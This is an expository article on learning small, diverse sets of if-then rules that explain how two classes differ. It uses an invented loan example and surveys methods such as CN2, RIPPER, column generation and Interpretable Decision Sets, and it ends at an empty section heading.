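# Small, Diverse Sets of Simple Rules That Explain How Two Classes Differ

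## What is being asked, and what counts as an answer

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into "will default" and "will repay", or e-mails into spam and everything else. Many classifiers are statistical models. A learning algorithm goes through a large number of past cases, each with its class attached (the label), and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. The resulting model often predicts well, but often nobody can tell from its many numbers why it put one applicant in one class and the next applicant in the other.

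One kind of explanation is a handful of if-then rules about things a person can check, such as "if the applicant missed a payment, predict default". Researchers have worked on finding such rules for decades, under names like rule induction, subgroup discovery and contrast set learning. Ideally the rules are few, short, and not all variations on one another. These criteria need definitions, and so does the question the rules are meant to answer.

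### A question about the cases, or about a model

The question "Why are these two classes separated?" can be about the cases or about a model. A lender with ten years of records may want to know how the borrowers who defaulted differed from the ones who paid. That question needs no model, because the labels record what the borrowers did. An applicant whom the lender's software has just turned down wants to know what the software relies on, and a correct answer reports that even if it is a silly basis for the decision.

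*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) showed how much the answers to the two questions can differ. It studied Shapley values, a game-theory method for splitting a payoff fairly among players. Here the payoff is a model's output for one case and the players are the attributes. Splitting it requires working out the expected output when only some of the attributes are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. The observational way uses values that usually accompany the known ones, while the interventional way ignores any such relationship. The team used American health-survey data to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, but observational ones gave it some because it correlates with attributes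 the model did use.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what one wants to know, as Chen and colleagues showed by trying both methods on two tasks. For loans, they trained a model to predict default and let hypothetical applicants reset their top-ranked attributes to the average, one after another. The interventional ranking brought the predicted odds of default down much faster, because changing an attribute that the model doesn't use doesn't affect its prediction. For biology, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so that they knew the right answer. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. Their model was sparse, and a sparse model tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others, which may well include genes that matter. Both experiments tested importance scores, but the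 same ambiguity applies to rules, because a rule also names some attributes and leaves others out.

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call the two goals "model audit" and "scientific inference", and complain that researchers keep mixing them up. An auditor is sceptical of the model and judges it against an outside standard, perhaps a law. She may also care how it behaves on combinations of attributes that never occur in reality. A scientist trusts the model, at least for the moment, and hopes to learn about the world from it. The scientist still depends on the auditor, because a pattern in a bad model is evidence only about the model.

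The field has no settled terminology for this. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) reserves "interpretability" for insight into the data and "explainability" for insight into the model, while Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, uses the two words interchangeably. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) notes that "explanation" has no consistent definition in machine learning, and defines it as whatever a person would answer when asked why a given case has its label. That question is also about the data, but it concerns one case at a time, whereas a rule set describes a whole class.

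Neither reading requires the rules to state causes. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a collection of images in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to call every orange object a basketball and do very well, even on held-out images from the same collection. "Orange" would then correctly describe both how the labelled images differ and what the model relies on, but it isn't what makes something a basketball. Lipton also discusses a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. "If asthma, then lower risk" would describe the records correctly, but it would be dangerous for a hospital to use it to decide which patients can wait.

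### Conditions, rules and rule sets

An attribute is a property of a case that a person can understand and check, such as "missed a payment". A condition is a test on one attribute that is true or false for each case, such as "missed a payment = yes" or "age at least 50". A rule consists of one or more conditions, joined by "and", and the class they predict. It fires on a case when all its conditions are true. A rule set is an unordered collection of rules.

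With two classes, it is convenient to have every rule predict the same one, called the positive class. A case is positive if it meets all the conditions of at least one rule, and negative otherwise. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "ands". *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl, 2026) gives an example with three rules over six attributes: "1 and 2 and 6", "3 and 4", and "5" alone. A case with only attributes 1, 3 and 6 is negative because it meets two of the three conditions in the first rule, one of the two in the second, and none in the third.

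Rule sets can also contain rules for different classes, but they then need extra steps to classify some cases. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) adds a default label for cases where no rule fires and a tie-break for cases where several do. Across its datasets, one or the other was used for 14% to 22% of cases. In the two-class form, the default is the negative class and ties cannot arise.

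A rule list joins its rules with "else if", so each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule matched. A reader therefore has to remember all the earlier rules to understand a later one. A decision tree sends each case through a branching series of tests to exactly one endpoint, so its paths are, as Pammer and colleagues put it, ordered and mutually exclusive.

### Twelve loan applicants

An invented example illustrates the remaining definitions. Twelve people took out loans. Six defaulted (P1 to P6, the positive class) and six repaid (N1 to N6). The lender recorded four yes/no attributes for each person.

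| Applicant | A: missed a payment | B: debt above half of income | C: account under a year old | D: irregular income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | yes | yes | no | no | defaulted |
| P2 | yes | yes | no | no | defaulted |
| P3 | yes | yes | no | no | defaulted |
| P4 | yes | yes | no | no | defaulted |
| P5 | yes | no | yes | yes | defaulted |
| P6 | no | no | yes | yes | defaulted |
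| N1 | no | no | yes | no | repaid |
| N2 | no | no | yes | no | repaid |
| N3 | no | no | no | yes | repaid |
| N4 | no | no | no | yes | repaid |
| N5 | no | no | no | no | repaid |
| N6 | no | no | no | no | repaid |

The shortest decent answer is the single rule "A", which predicts that anyone who missed a payment defaults. It applies to P1 to P5 and to nobody who repaid, but it misses P6, so it gets 11 of 12 right.

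Another answer is "B, or C and D". Its first rule, "B", covers P1 to P4, and its second, "C and D", covers P5 and P6. Neither rule covers anyone who repaid, so this answer gets 12 of 12 right, and it shares no attribute with "A". C and D are useful only in combination, because each is true of two defaulters and two repayers.

The coverage of a rule is the set of cases that meet all its conditions, whatever their labels. "B" covers four applicants and "C" would also cover four, but coverage does not measure whether a rule is right. The accuracy of a rule set is the share of cases to which it gives the true label, which is 11/12 for "A" and 12/12 for "B, or C and D". Both figures come from the same twelve people used to find the rules, so they tend to overstate accuracy. A reliable estimate requires other cases.

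Complexity is the number of rules and conditions. "A" has one rule and one condition, and "B, or C and D" has two rules and three conditions. Lakkaraju and colleagues count the rules and the conditions per rule separately, while *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) counts all the conditions and adds one for the default, so these examples have sizes 2 and 4. A low count matters because rules are not automatically readable. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

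Pammer and colleagues choose the rule set that minimises the number of mistakes plus a penalty p for each condition, where p is measured in mistakes. The total is 1 + p for "A" and 3p for "B, or C and D", so the two are equal at p = 1/2. Someone who would accept an extra condition only if it removed more than half a mistake should prefer "A". Someone who would accept one for a smaller improvement should prefer the longer answer. The choice of p depends on the reader's preference and can't be determined from the table of applicants.

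Fidelity applies only when the rules are meant to describe a model. It is the share of cases on which a rule set gives the same output as that model, right or wrong. (Li instead uses the word for closeness to the true relationships in the data.) Suppose the lender uses the model "A, or C and D", unknown to the applicants. That model labels all twelve people correctly. So does "B, or C and D", which therefore has a fidelity of 12/12, and anyone who read it as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that debt counts against applicants. The model does not use debt, and the outputs match only because everyone with high debt in these records had also missed a payment. The rule "A" has a lower fidelity, 11/12, but the model does use the one attribute it names.

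An explanation of a model is faithful if it names what the model relies on, not merely what predicts its outputs. The rule set "B, or C and D" is not faithful here, but there is nothing wrong with it as an answer to someone who asked about the loans rather than the lender's software.

### Two senses of "diverse"

Diversity within a rule set means that the rules of one answer cover different cases. "B" and "C and D" do this perfectly, since no applicant falls under both. The answer "A, or C and D" also gets 12 of 12 right with two rules and three conditions, but both of its rules cover P5. Cases that fall under more than one rule of the same set make up the overlap. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat overlap as a drawback because it makes the boundaries between rules less clear. In the two-class form, overlap never changes a prediction, so the case against it is weaker and rests only on redundancy.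 Some readers may even like to know that P5 has two sufficient reasons.

The other sense concerns rival rule sets. These are complete alternative answers that use different attributes, and each separates the classes on its own, so only one is needed. For example, "A" and "B, or C and D" are rivals. The rules "B" and "C and D" within the second set are not, because dropping either one would leave some defaulters unexplained.

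Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, formalise this sense. They look for functions that are all accurate on the training cases but generalise differently, and they describe such functions as different hypotheses about how inputs imply labels. They want several because an expert who sees the options may know which one is likely to hold up outside the data, which cannot be learned from the data alone.

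There is a catch in calling "A" a rival, which is that it gets P6 wrong. If only perfect answers count, the twelve applicants allow no rivals with separate attributes at all. P6 differs from N1 only in D and from N3 only in C, so every rule set that gets all twelve right has to use both C and D. Rivals appear once one tolerates a small loss, and how many appear depends on how much loss one tolerates. (The collection of all models of a given kind whose score is within a stated margin of the best is known as the Rashomon set.)

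A thirteenth applicant comes in who missed a payment but has none of the other three attributes. The answer "A" classes her as a defaulter, while "B, or C and D" classes her as someone who will repay. No past applicant had that profile, so the records give no reason to prefer either prediction. Four yes/no attributes allow sixteen profiles. The twelve past applicants cover only six of them, and the two answers disagree on seven of the other ten.

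Larger experiments suggest that this also happens beyond tiny tables. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) reports tests on synthetic data for which the experimenters had written the true rules. With one rule of one condition, the system recovered a logically equivalent rule 99.5% of the time. With four rules of three conditions each, it recovered an equivalent set only 24% of the time, yet prediction accuracy stayed between 85% and 100%. These results show that a wrong rule set can predict well, but the 24% doesn't measure how often rival rule sets exist, because some of the failures presumably reflect a weak learner rather than ambiguous data.

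Li gives a less extreme example, using 10,000 simulated credit scores from a known linear formula. Five kinds of model all learned the formula with low error, but their importance scores differed, and two of the five ranked the attributes in the wrong order. All five agreed on the two most important attributes, and the pair that changed places, past delinquencies and credit utilisation, were nearly tied in the formula (24 against 25). The results are therefore weaker evidence than Li suggests that no single explanation is safe.

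Researchers have taken four broad routes to a rule-based answer. Some learn the rules directly from the labels, so the rule set is itself the classifier, and the concern is how much accuracy it loses. Others train a stronger model first and distil rules from it, but those rules may not be faithful to the model, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. A third route is to offer several rival rule sets and let someone with outside knowledge choose. The fourth is to have a language model write the attributes, which helps when the cases are texts or pictures and there is no table with columns A to D. On every route, it is an open question how useful the rules are, meaning how much they improve what a person can do, and neither accuracy nor faithfulness guarantees usefulness. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) requires that an insight lead to decisions people would not have taken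 without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls for the decision problem to be written down. For a developer debugging a model, for example, the measure is how well the repaired model does on new cases.

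## Learning a small rule set directly from the labels

The most direct method uses only the lender's records. An algorithm searches them for a short rule set that gets most of the labels right, and the lender then uses that rule set to make decisions. The best-known advocate of this approach is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the usual alternative, which uses two models. One is a black box, meaning a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret, and the other is a simpler model meant to explain it. The simpler model can't match the black box everywhere, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. A rule set that is itself the classifier needs no second model to explain it, so when it turns someone down because of "C and D",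 that is the actual reason.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, so if 1% of the entries are mistyped, more than half of the forms will contain an error. It also doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. She compares it with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A judge can easily see that these rules don't use the current crime either. Rudin reports that COMPAS and the three rules had similar error rates on those records.

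*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more work, because someone has to know the field well enough to choose meaningful attributes and the computation is harder.

The argument applies only to people who can choose the classifier. An applicant turned down by a lender's existing software learns nothing about that software from a rule set someone else learned from the same records. The argument also doesn't help much when the question is about the borrowers, because a rule set used as the classifier describes that classifier exactly but can still be wrong about who defaults.

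### Turning a table into conditions

Most of these methods need a fixed list of yes/no conditions before the search starts. The loan table already has yes/no columns, but somebody had to decide to split debt at half of income. A category such as housing usually gets one condition for each value ("rents", "owns") and one for its negation. For a number, one can either divide the range into intervals and treat each as a category, or compare the number with a series of thresholds. In *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) placed thresholds at the deciles of the data. Each of the nine thresholds gives an "at most" and a "more than" condition, so a single column becomes eighteen conditions.

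The thresholds chosen in this step limit which rules the search can find. If the risk jumps at 47% of income and the nearest thresholds are 40% and 55%, no search can find the right rule, because it isn't among the candidates. More closely spaced thresholds reduce this problem but make the search larger.

### Finding one rule at a time

Sequential covering, the oldest of the methods here, finds one good rule, removes the cases it covers, and looks for the next rule among the remaining cases. Clark and Niblett (1989) describe a classic version in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*. To find a rule, CN2 starts with no conditions and tries adding each possible one. It keeps a limited number of the best candidates, tries adding another condition to each, and continues until no addition is worthwhile.

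The loan table illustrates this. Suppose the score for adding a condition is the number of defaulters covered times the gain in purity, measured in bits. (This is the "information gain" used in RIPPER, a later algorithm of the same family.) Half of the twelve applicants defaulted, but everyone with A did. Going from half to all is a gain of one bit, and A covers five defaulters, so it scores 5. B scores 4. C and D each cover two defaulters and two repayers, which is no purer than the whole table, so they score 0. A has the highest score, and it needs no second condition because it covers no repayers.

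The algorithm removes P1 to P5, which leaves P6 and the six people who repaid. A and B no longer cover anyone. C and D each cover P6 and two repayers, so the algorithm can pick either first. Adding the other then excludes the repayers. The final answer is "A, or C and D", which classifies all twelve people correctly.

The search never looked at "B, or C and D", because B lost in the first round. That did no harm here, since the two answers have the same size and accuracy, but it can. Imagine six other defaulters and three rules that cover no repayers. X covers defaulters 2 to 5, Y covers 1 to 3, and Z covers 4 to 6. A greedy search takes X first because it covers the most, and then still needs Y and Z to reach 1 and 6, although Y and Z would have been enough from the start. A clean-up step could delete X afterwards, but deleting can't bring in a better rule that the search passed over. Rudin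 complains that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. (She offers this as an illustration and doesn't cite a measurement for it.)

Rules found late can also look more accurate than they are. The algorithm tested "C and D" only on the seven people who were left. In a larger table, "A" would probably cover some repayers too, and the algorithm would remove them along with the defaulters. A later rule might cover many of the same repayers and still look perfect on the people who remain. This doesn't make the predictions worse, because "A" already gets those repayers wrong, but someone who reads the later rule on its own will overestimate its accuracy.

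"C and D" covers only one new person, P6, which could easily be a coincidence. CN2 has a significance test for this, which compares the classes of the covered cases with what a random draw of the same size would give. The statistic is 2 × Σ f × ln(f/e), where f is the observed number in each class and e is the expected number. "A" covers five defaulters where a random draw would give 2.5, so its statistic is 2 × 5 × ln 2, or about 6.9. "C and D" covers one defaulter where a draw from the remaining seven people would give 1/7, so its statistic is 2 × ln 7, or about 3.9. The conventional cut-offs are 3.84 at the 5% level and 6.63 at the 1% level. Both rules pass at 5%, but only "A" passes at 1%, which leaves a single rule that gets 11 of 12 people right. Twelve cases are too few for these cut-offs to be reliable, but the example shows that a significance level chosen in advance can determine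 how many rules the reader sees.

*Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) introduced RIPPER, which holds back data to avoid keeping conditions that fit only by coincidence. It grows each rule on two thirds of the remaining cases, adding conditions until the rule covers no negatives there. Then it tries cutting conditions off the end and keeps the version with the highest (p − n)/(p + n) on the other third, where p and n are the numbers of positives and negatives covered. This formula corrects a flaw in IREP, the algorithm Cohen was improving, whose score ranked a rule covering 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives above one covering 1,000 positives and one negative.

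RIPPER decides when to stop adding rules by counting the bits needed to write down the rules and their exceptions. It stops once that total is more than 64 bits above the lowest so far, then deletes any rule whose removal lowers the total. For numeric features, it tries the values that occur in the data as thresholds, so none have to be set in advance.

The main advantage of greedy search is speed. On an artificial problem with 500,000 cases, IREP took about seven minutes of computing time. Cohen extrapolated that C4.5rules, an established rule learner, would have needed 79 years. RIPPER's running time also grows almost in proportion to the number of cases.

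### Listing candidates first

One can instead list many candidate rules and then choose a good combination. The list usually contains every rule whose support, the share of cases it covers, exceeds some threshold. Adding a condition to a rule can never raise its support, so once a rule falls below the threshold, the program can skip every longer rule that contains it.

With a threshold of 25% and no negations, the loan table yields five candidate rules: "A", "B", "C", "D" and "A and B". The rule "C and D" is excluded because it covers only two of the twelve people, or 17%, and without it no rule set classifies everyone correctly. Lowering the threshold to 15% adds "C and D" to the candidates and makes perfect rule sets possible again. Someone who sees only the final rule set can't tell that the 25% threshold excluded the perfect ones.

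In practice, the lists of candidate rules are long even with strict limits. When Dash and colleagues tested a method called Bayesian Rule Sets, they mined only rules with at least 5% support and at most three conditions, but they still had to cut the list to 5,000 on every dataset. They also tried the code of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which didn't finish in a practical time with more than 1,000 candidates.

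Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, object that common rules are the wrong candidates, because a rule can be common without separating the classes. In the loan table, "C" covers a third of the applicants but is right about half of them. One alternative is to list the accurate rules.

### Why the search is hard

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Four attributes without negations allow 15 rules, and these allow 32,768 rule sets, since a set can include or omit each rule. *Adult*, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than a certain income, has 130 conditions in the version that Pammer and colleagues used. That allows about 10^39 rules, although many of them combine conditions that cannot all be true.

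A problem with many possibilities may still have a shortcut, but Zhang and Gionis show that there is probably no general one for accurate rules. They define a rule's accuracy as the share of the cases it covers that have the predicted label. They prove that counting the rules above a given accuracy is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. They also prove that deciding whether there is a rule with a given accuracy and at least t conditions is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would lead to fast methods for all of them.

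The second proof is short enough to sketch. It starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete. There are two groups of points, with links between some points on the left and some on the right, and the question is whether one can pick k points on each side so that every picked point on the left has a link to every picked point on the right. Zhang and Gionis turn this into a table of cases:

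1. Each point on the left becomes a positive case, and each point on the right becomes an attribute. A case has an attribute if there is a link between the two points.
2. They add one negative case that has all the attributes. Every possible rule covers it.
3. A rule that covers p positive cases therefore has accuracy p/(p + 1). Demanding an accuracy of at least k/(k + 1) amounts to demanding that the rule cover at least k positive cases.
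4. If the rule must also have at least k conditions, it exists exactly when some k cases share some k attributes, and that is the original question.

So anyone who could always find such rules quickly could also solve the linking problem quickly. The counting result uses the same trick, with one negative case that has every feature. Zhang and Gionis add a third result: under a widely believed assumption, one can't even draw accurate rules at random with roughly equal chances. Their method instead draws rules efficiently with unequal chances, favouring those that cover many positives and few negatives.

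These results are less discouraging for short rules, because the NP-completeness proof is about rules with *at least* t conditions, and a person who wants a simple answer asks for *at most* a few. With 130 conditions there are only 366,275 rules of length one to three, and a computer can check them all. Choosing a set of rules is harder. There are more than 10^20 ways to choose four of them, and the best first rule may not belong to the best set of four, as the example with X, Y and Z showed. The proofs also concern the worst case, and real tables may be much easier. According to Rudin, CORELS took under a minute to find its three rules for Broward County and prove that they were optimal for its objective.

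### Searching for the best rule set

The exact methods begin by defining what "best" means. Rudin's version is to minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size,

where λ is a penalty per term, like p in the loan example, but measured as a share of the cases instead of in mistakes. She gives a good reason for solving such a problem properly. When a greedy method does badly, one can't tell whether short rules are unable to fit the data or whether the method just failed to find the right ones.

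Dash and colleagues cap the size of the rule set instead of penalising it. A rule's size is 1 plus its number of conditions, and the sizes may not add up to more than a chosen number C. Within that cap, they minimise a loss equal to the number of positive cases that no rule covers plus, for each negative case, the number of rules that cover it. Choosing rules to minimise this loss is the *master problem*. It has one yes/no variable for every possible rule, so it is too large to write out for a table of realistic size. They therefore use column generation, which starts with a handful of rules and adds others only when they would help reduce the loss.

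To find out which rules would help, the method first relaxes the master problem so that it may choose fractions of a rule. This makes it a linear program, and the solution of a linear program comes with prices. Each positive case has a price that reflects how much the loss would fall if the case were easier to cover, and there is also a price for each unit of size. A second optimisation, the *pricing problem*, then searches for the rule with the lowest value of

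negatives covered − total price of the positives covered + price of size × (1 + number of conditions).

If the value is below zero, the rule can improve the solution, so the method adds it and solves the master problem again to update the dual variables. When no rule has a value below zero, the method has solved the relaxed problem without listing most of the rules.

On the loan table, suppose the cap is 5 and the method starts with "A" alone. The only loss comes from P6, so P6 has a dual value of 1 and the other defaulters have 0. The size cap also has a dual value of 0, because "A" uses only 2 of the 5 allowed. In the pricing problem, "C" has a value of 2 − 1 = 1, because it covers two repayers as well as P6. "C and D" covers P6 and no repayers, so its value is 0 − 1 = −1. The method adds "C and D", which brings the loss to zero, so it can stop.

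With a cap of 4, "A" and "C and D" no longer fit together, because "A" counts as 2 toward the cap and "C and D" counts as 3. The best solution to the relaxed problem includes all of "A" and two thirds of "C and D", which leaves a third of P6 uncovered and gives a loss of 1/3. A real rule set can't have a lower loss than this, and its loss is a whole number, so its loss must be at least 1. "A" alone has a loss of 1, which proves that it is the best answer within the cap without the need to check the others.

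Dash and colleagues could get proofs like this only for small datasets, with up to a couple of thousand cases and a few hundred conditions. For larger ones, they limited the time for each pricing problem, used random samples of the cases and conditions, and gave up the guarantee. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) also stops at a time limit. Both methods then pick the best combination of the rules generated so far, which may not include every rule in the best answer.

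Pammer and colleagues fix the number of rules in advance and have the solver construct them all at once, instead of listing rules. For each rule and each condition, the solver has a yes/no variable that is 1 if the rule contains the condition. It sets these variables to minimise mistakes plus the penalty per condition. Their first version also had a yes/no variable for whether each rule fires on each case. The improved version omits these, because the conditions in a rule already determine whether it fires. With 1,024 cases, ten attributes and twenty rules, this reduces the number of yes/no variables from over 22,000 to a few hundred.

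Exact optimisation is still slow on large tables. On *Adult*, which has more than 48,000 cases, the solver's accuracy was 76.07% after both five and fifteen minutes. About 76% of the people belong to the larger class, so the solver had probably found nothing better than assigning everyone to that class. After two hours it had reached 80.28%. When Pammer and colleagues gave it RIPPER's rules as a starting point, it reached 84.75% in five minutes. They got their best result, 85.52%, by also forbidding 70% of the pairings that RIPPER hadn't used. For a table of this size, then, exact optimisation was mainly useful for improving rules that a greedy method had already found.

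### Training a network and reading off the rules

Neural networks learn by making many small adjustments to their internal numbers, each in the direction that reduces the error. This scales well to large tables, but a rule either contains a condition or doesn't, so there is nothing to adjust gradually. Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-SPARSE*, found a way to train a network whose parts one can afterwards convert into rules. (All three are affiliated with a company that sells the method.)

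Each node in their network scores the available conditions and keeps only the k with the highest scores, using the "top-k" operator. It then computes a weighted sum of those k inputs, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise.

A small change in a score usually doesn't change which k conditions score highest, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the score during training. Soegeng and colleagues therefore compute the adjustments with a soft version of the choice, which selects condition i to the degree σ(sᵢ/τ + c). Here sᵢ is the condition's score, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, τ controls how sharp the choice is, and the method sets c so that the degrees add up to exactly k. A condition that just missed the top k now has some influence, so its score can rise. When the network makes predictions, it uses the hard top-k choice,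 so each node depends on only k conditions.

A node with few inputs can be converted exactly into a rule. With k yes/no inputs, it can receive only 2^k patterns, so one can try them all and write the outputs in a truth table. Suppose a node uses A, C and D, with weights 2, 1 and 1 and the constant −1.5. It outputs 1 for five of the eight patterns: the four that include A, and the one with C and D but not A. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure from circuit design, repeatedly merges rows that differ in a single input, then picks the fewest merged terms that cover all the original rows. Here it turns the five rows into "A, or C and D".

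Soegeng and colleagues shorten the formulas further, however, which weakens the claim of exactness. If a pattern never occurs in the training data, they let Quine–McCluskey assign it whichever output gives the shorter formula. For nodes with six inputs, this step cut the average formula from 19.2 conditions to 7.1, so much of the simplicity comes from it. But the shorter formula can disagree with the node. For example, a node might output 1 for applicants who have missed a payment or have high debt. Everyone with high debt in the loan table has also missed a payment, so the formula can shrink to "missed a payment". For a new applicant with high debt and no missed payment, the node outputs 1 but the printed formula gives 0. This is the gap Rudin wanted to avoid, and it remains unless one classifies with the printed formulas instead of the network's own nodes.

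The network also multiplies each formula by a weight, adds weighted terms for single attributes, and turns the total into a probability, so its output isn't a plain rule set. A reader has to do some arithmetic to see why a case came out positive, because other formulas may outweigh one that is true.

### Proofs of optimality and new cases

When a solver proves that a rule set is optimal, no other rule set of the allowed form scores better on the training cases, given the conditions chosen at the start. This is useful when accuracy is poor. If the best possible set of three short rules still gets a quarter of the records wrong, the algorithm is not the cause, and one can look for better attributes or allow longer rules.

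The proof doesn't show how well the rules will work on new applicants. A thorough search finds real patterns more reliably than a greedy one, but it also finds more coincidences, and some labels in the records may be wrong. The size limit is the main protection against fitting these coincidences and errors, but the right limit also has to be estimated from data. On a heart-disease dataset of 299 patients, Dash and colleagues found that the best limit gave 81.3% accuracy on held-out patients. When they chose the limit using only the training patients, as anyone would have to in practice, accuracy was 78.9%.

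There can also be more than one optimal answer. For a table the size of the loan table, the penalty that Pammer and colleagues settled on makes a condition count about a tenth as much as a mistake, so adding conditions to get P6 right is worthwhile. "A, or C and D" and "B, or C and D" both make no mistakes and use three conditions, the fewest that a perfect answer can have. They are therefore tied, and a solver may return either one with a valid proof that it is optimal, although they classify the thirteenth applicant differently.

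## Choosing rules that cover different cases

A penalty on length removes a rule that adds nothing, but it still allows two rules to share most of their cases. In the loan table, P5 matches both rules in "A, or C and D". On a larger table, the rules in a short answer may all cover roughly the same defaulters, with each rule adding only a few new ones. Some methods therefore measure overlap directly and look for rules that cover different cases.

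### Why overlap is a problem

Overlap between rules for the same class is merely repetitive, and it is the only kind that occurs in the two-class form. When overlapping rules predict different classes, the classifier needs a way to choose between them. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, give two rules for diagnosing heart disease. One predicts no disease for patients with a normal thalassemia result, no major vessels coloured on a fluoroscopy scan and a resting blood pressure below 127. The other predicts disease for patients over 41 whose chest pain type is "asymptomatic" and whose maximum heart rate is at most 159. A patient can meet all six conditions. Although each rule looks complete on its own, the reader can't tell from either one what the classifier will predict for that patient.

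Lakkaraju and colleagues break the tie by using the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data, which combines how often the rule is right with how much of its class it finds. The unordered version of CN2 averages the class probabilities of all the rules that fire. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) argues that most "unordered" rule sets have a hidden order. If a higher-ranked rule can override the one that fired, the reader has to check all the higher-ranked rules first, just as in a rule list. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) adds that existing methods deal with overlaps only after learning the rules.

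Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) call this kind of conflict "negative overlap" in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*. They detect it by using a logic solver to check whether any possible case could meet the conditions of both rules. They also give the solver background constraints, such as that a length of 17 can't exceed 30. If a rule fires and has no negative overlap with any other rule, its conditions guarantee the prediction, so a reader can accept it as an explanation without looking at the other rules.

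Popular software often produces rules that can give different predictions for the same case. In rule sets from the Orange toolkit, Siala and colleagues found that about half of the pairs of rules with different predictions could overlap in this way. The figure was 99% for a system called Boomer, which is unsurprising because Boomer is designed to add up the votes of many rules. A pair counts as overlapping if any possible case meets both rules, even if no such case ever occurs, so these percentages don't measure how many actual predictions need a tie-break.

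### Seven terms in one score

Lakkaraju and colleagues were early to include overlap in the score that the search maximises. Their method, Interpretable Decision Sets, starts from a list of M common combinations of conditions and can attach any class to each one. N is the number of cases, and L is the number of conditions in the longest combination. The score is a weighted sum of seven terms, and the user chooses the weights.

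| Term | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | M − number of rules | few rules |
| f2 | L × M − total number of conditions | short rules |
| f3 | N × M² − cases shared by pairs of rules for the same class | little repetition |
| f4 | N × M² − cases shared by pairs of rules for different classes | few conflicts |
| f5 | number of classes with at least one rule | a description of every class |
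| f6 | N × M − cases covered by rules for the wrong class | precise rules |
| f7 | number of cases that some rule covers correctly | few missed cases |

Keeping f3 and f4 separate allows a heavier penalty for conflicts than for repetition. The large constants keep every term non-negative, as the search procedure requires.

The procedure also needs the score to be submodular, meaning that a rule adds less (or at most the same) to a larger rule set than to a smaller one inside it. For example, "C and D" correctly covers two new defaulters when it comes first but only one when "A" is already there. Finding the best rule set is still NP-hard, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use an approximate method called smooth local search:

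1. The program keeps a list of favoured rules, which is empty at first.
2. It draws many random rule sets. A favoured rule has a two-thirds chance of being in each set, and any other rule has a one-third chance.
3. For every candidate, it estimates how much the average score changes when the rule is in the set. Rules that clearly help join the favoured list, and favoured rules that clearly hurt leave it.
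4. When the list stops changing, the program compares a final random draw with the set of all rules *not* on the list, and returns the one with the higher score.

Taken literally, the last step would return hundreds of rules from a long list of candidates. Lakkaraju and colleagues report sets of about a dozen rules, so their program was presumably more selective.

The expected score is guaranteed to be at least about 2/5 of the best possible, but the constants in the score make this guarantee weaker than it sounds. Suppose the candidates for the loan table are "A", "B", "C", "D", "A and B" and "C and D", and all the weights are 1. The best rule set is "A" alone, with a score of 958. An empty rule set scores 954, which easily satisfies the guarantee. The constants grow with more candidates, and only very uneven weights could make the guarantee informative.

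The experiments are better evidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on the records of about 150,000 patients with one of six diseases. They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average pair of rules shared 9% of the patients, compared with 12% for CN2. Removing the overlap terms, f3 and f4, from the score raised this to 16% and left the AUC at 0.61, so the terms reduced overlap with almost no loss in prediction.

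However, the 9% is hard to interpret on its own. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, so an average of 9% per pair would result if every patient fell under four rules at once. That doesn't fit well with the report that the tie-break and the default together decided at most 22% of cases. The percentages are probably safer for comparing versions of the method than for measuring how often its rules overlap.

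Removing f1 and f2, the terms that reward few and short rules, reduced overlap to 4% and raised the AUC to 0.64, but it lengthened the average rule from 3.2 conditions to 6.9. A short rule usually covers many cases, so it is likely to share some with other rules. Adding conditions is an easy way to reduce this overlap, so a method that rewards low overlap must also limit rule length.

### Quality plus distance

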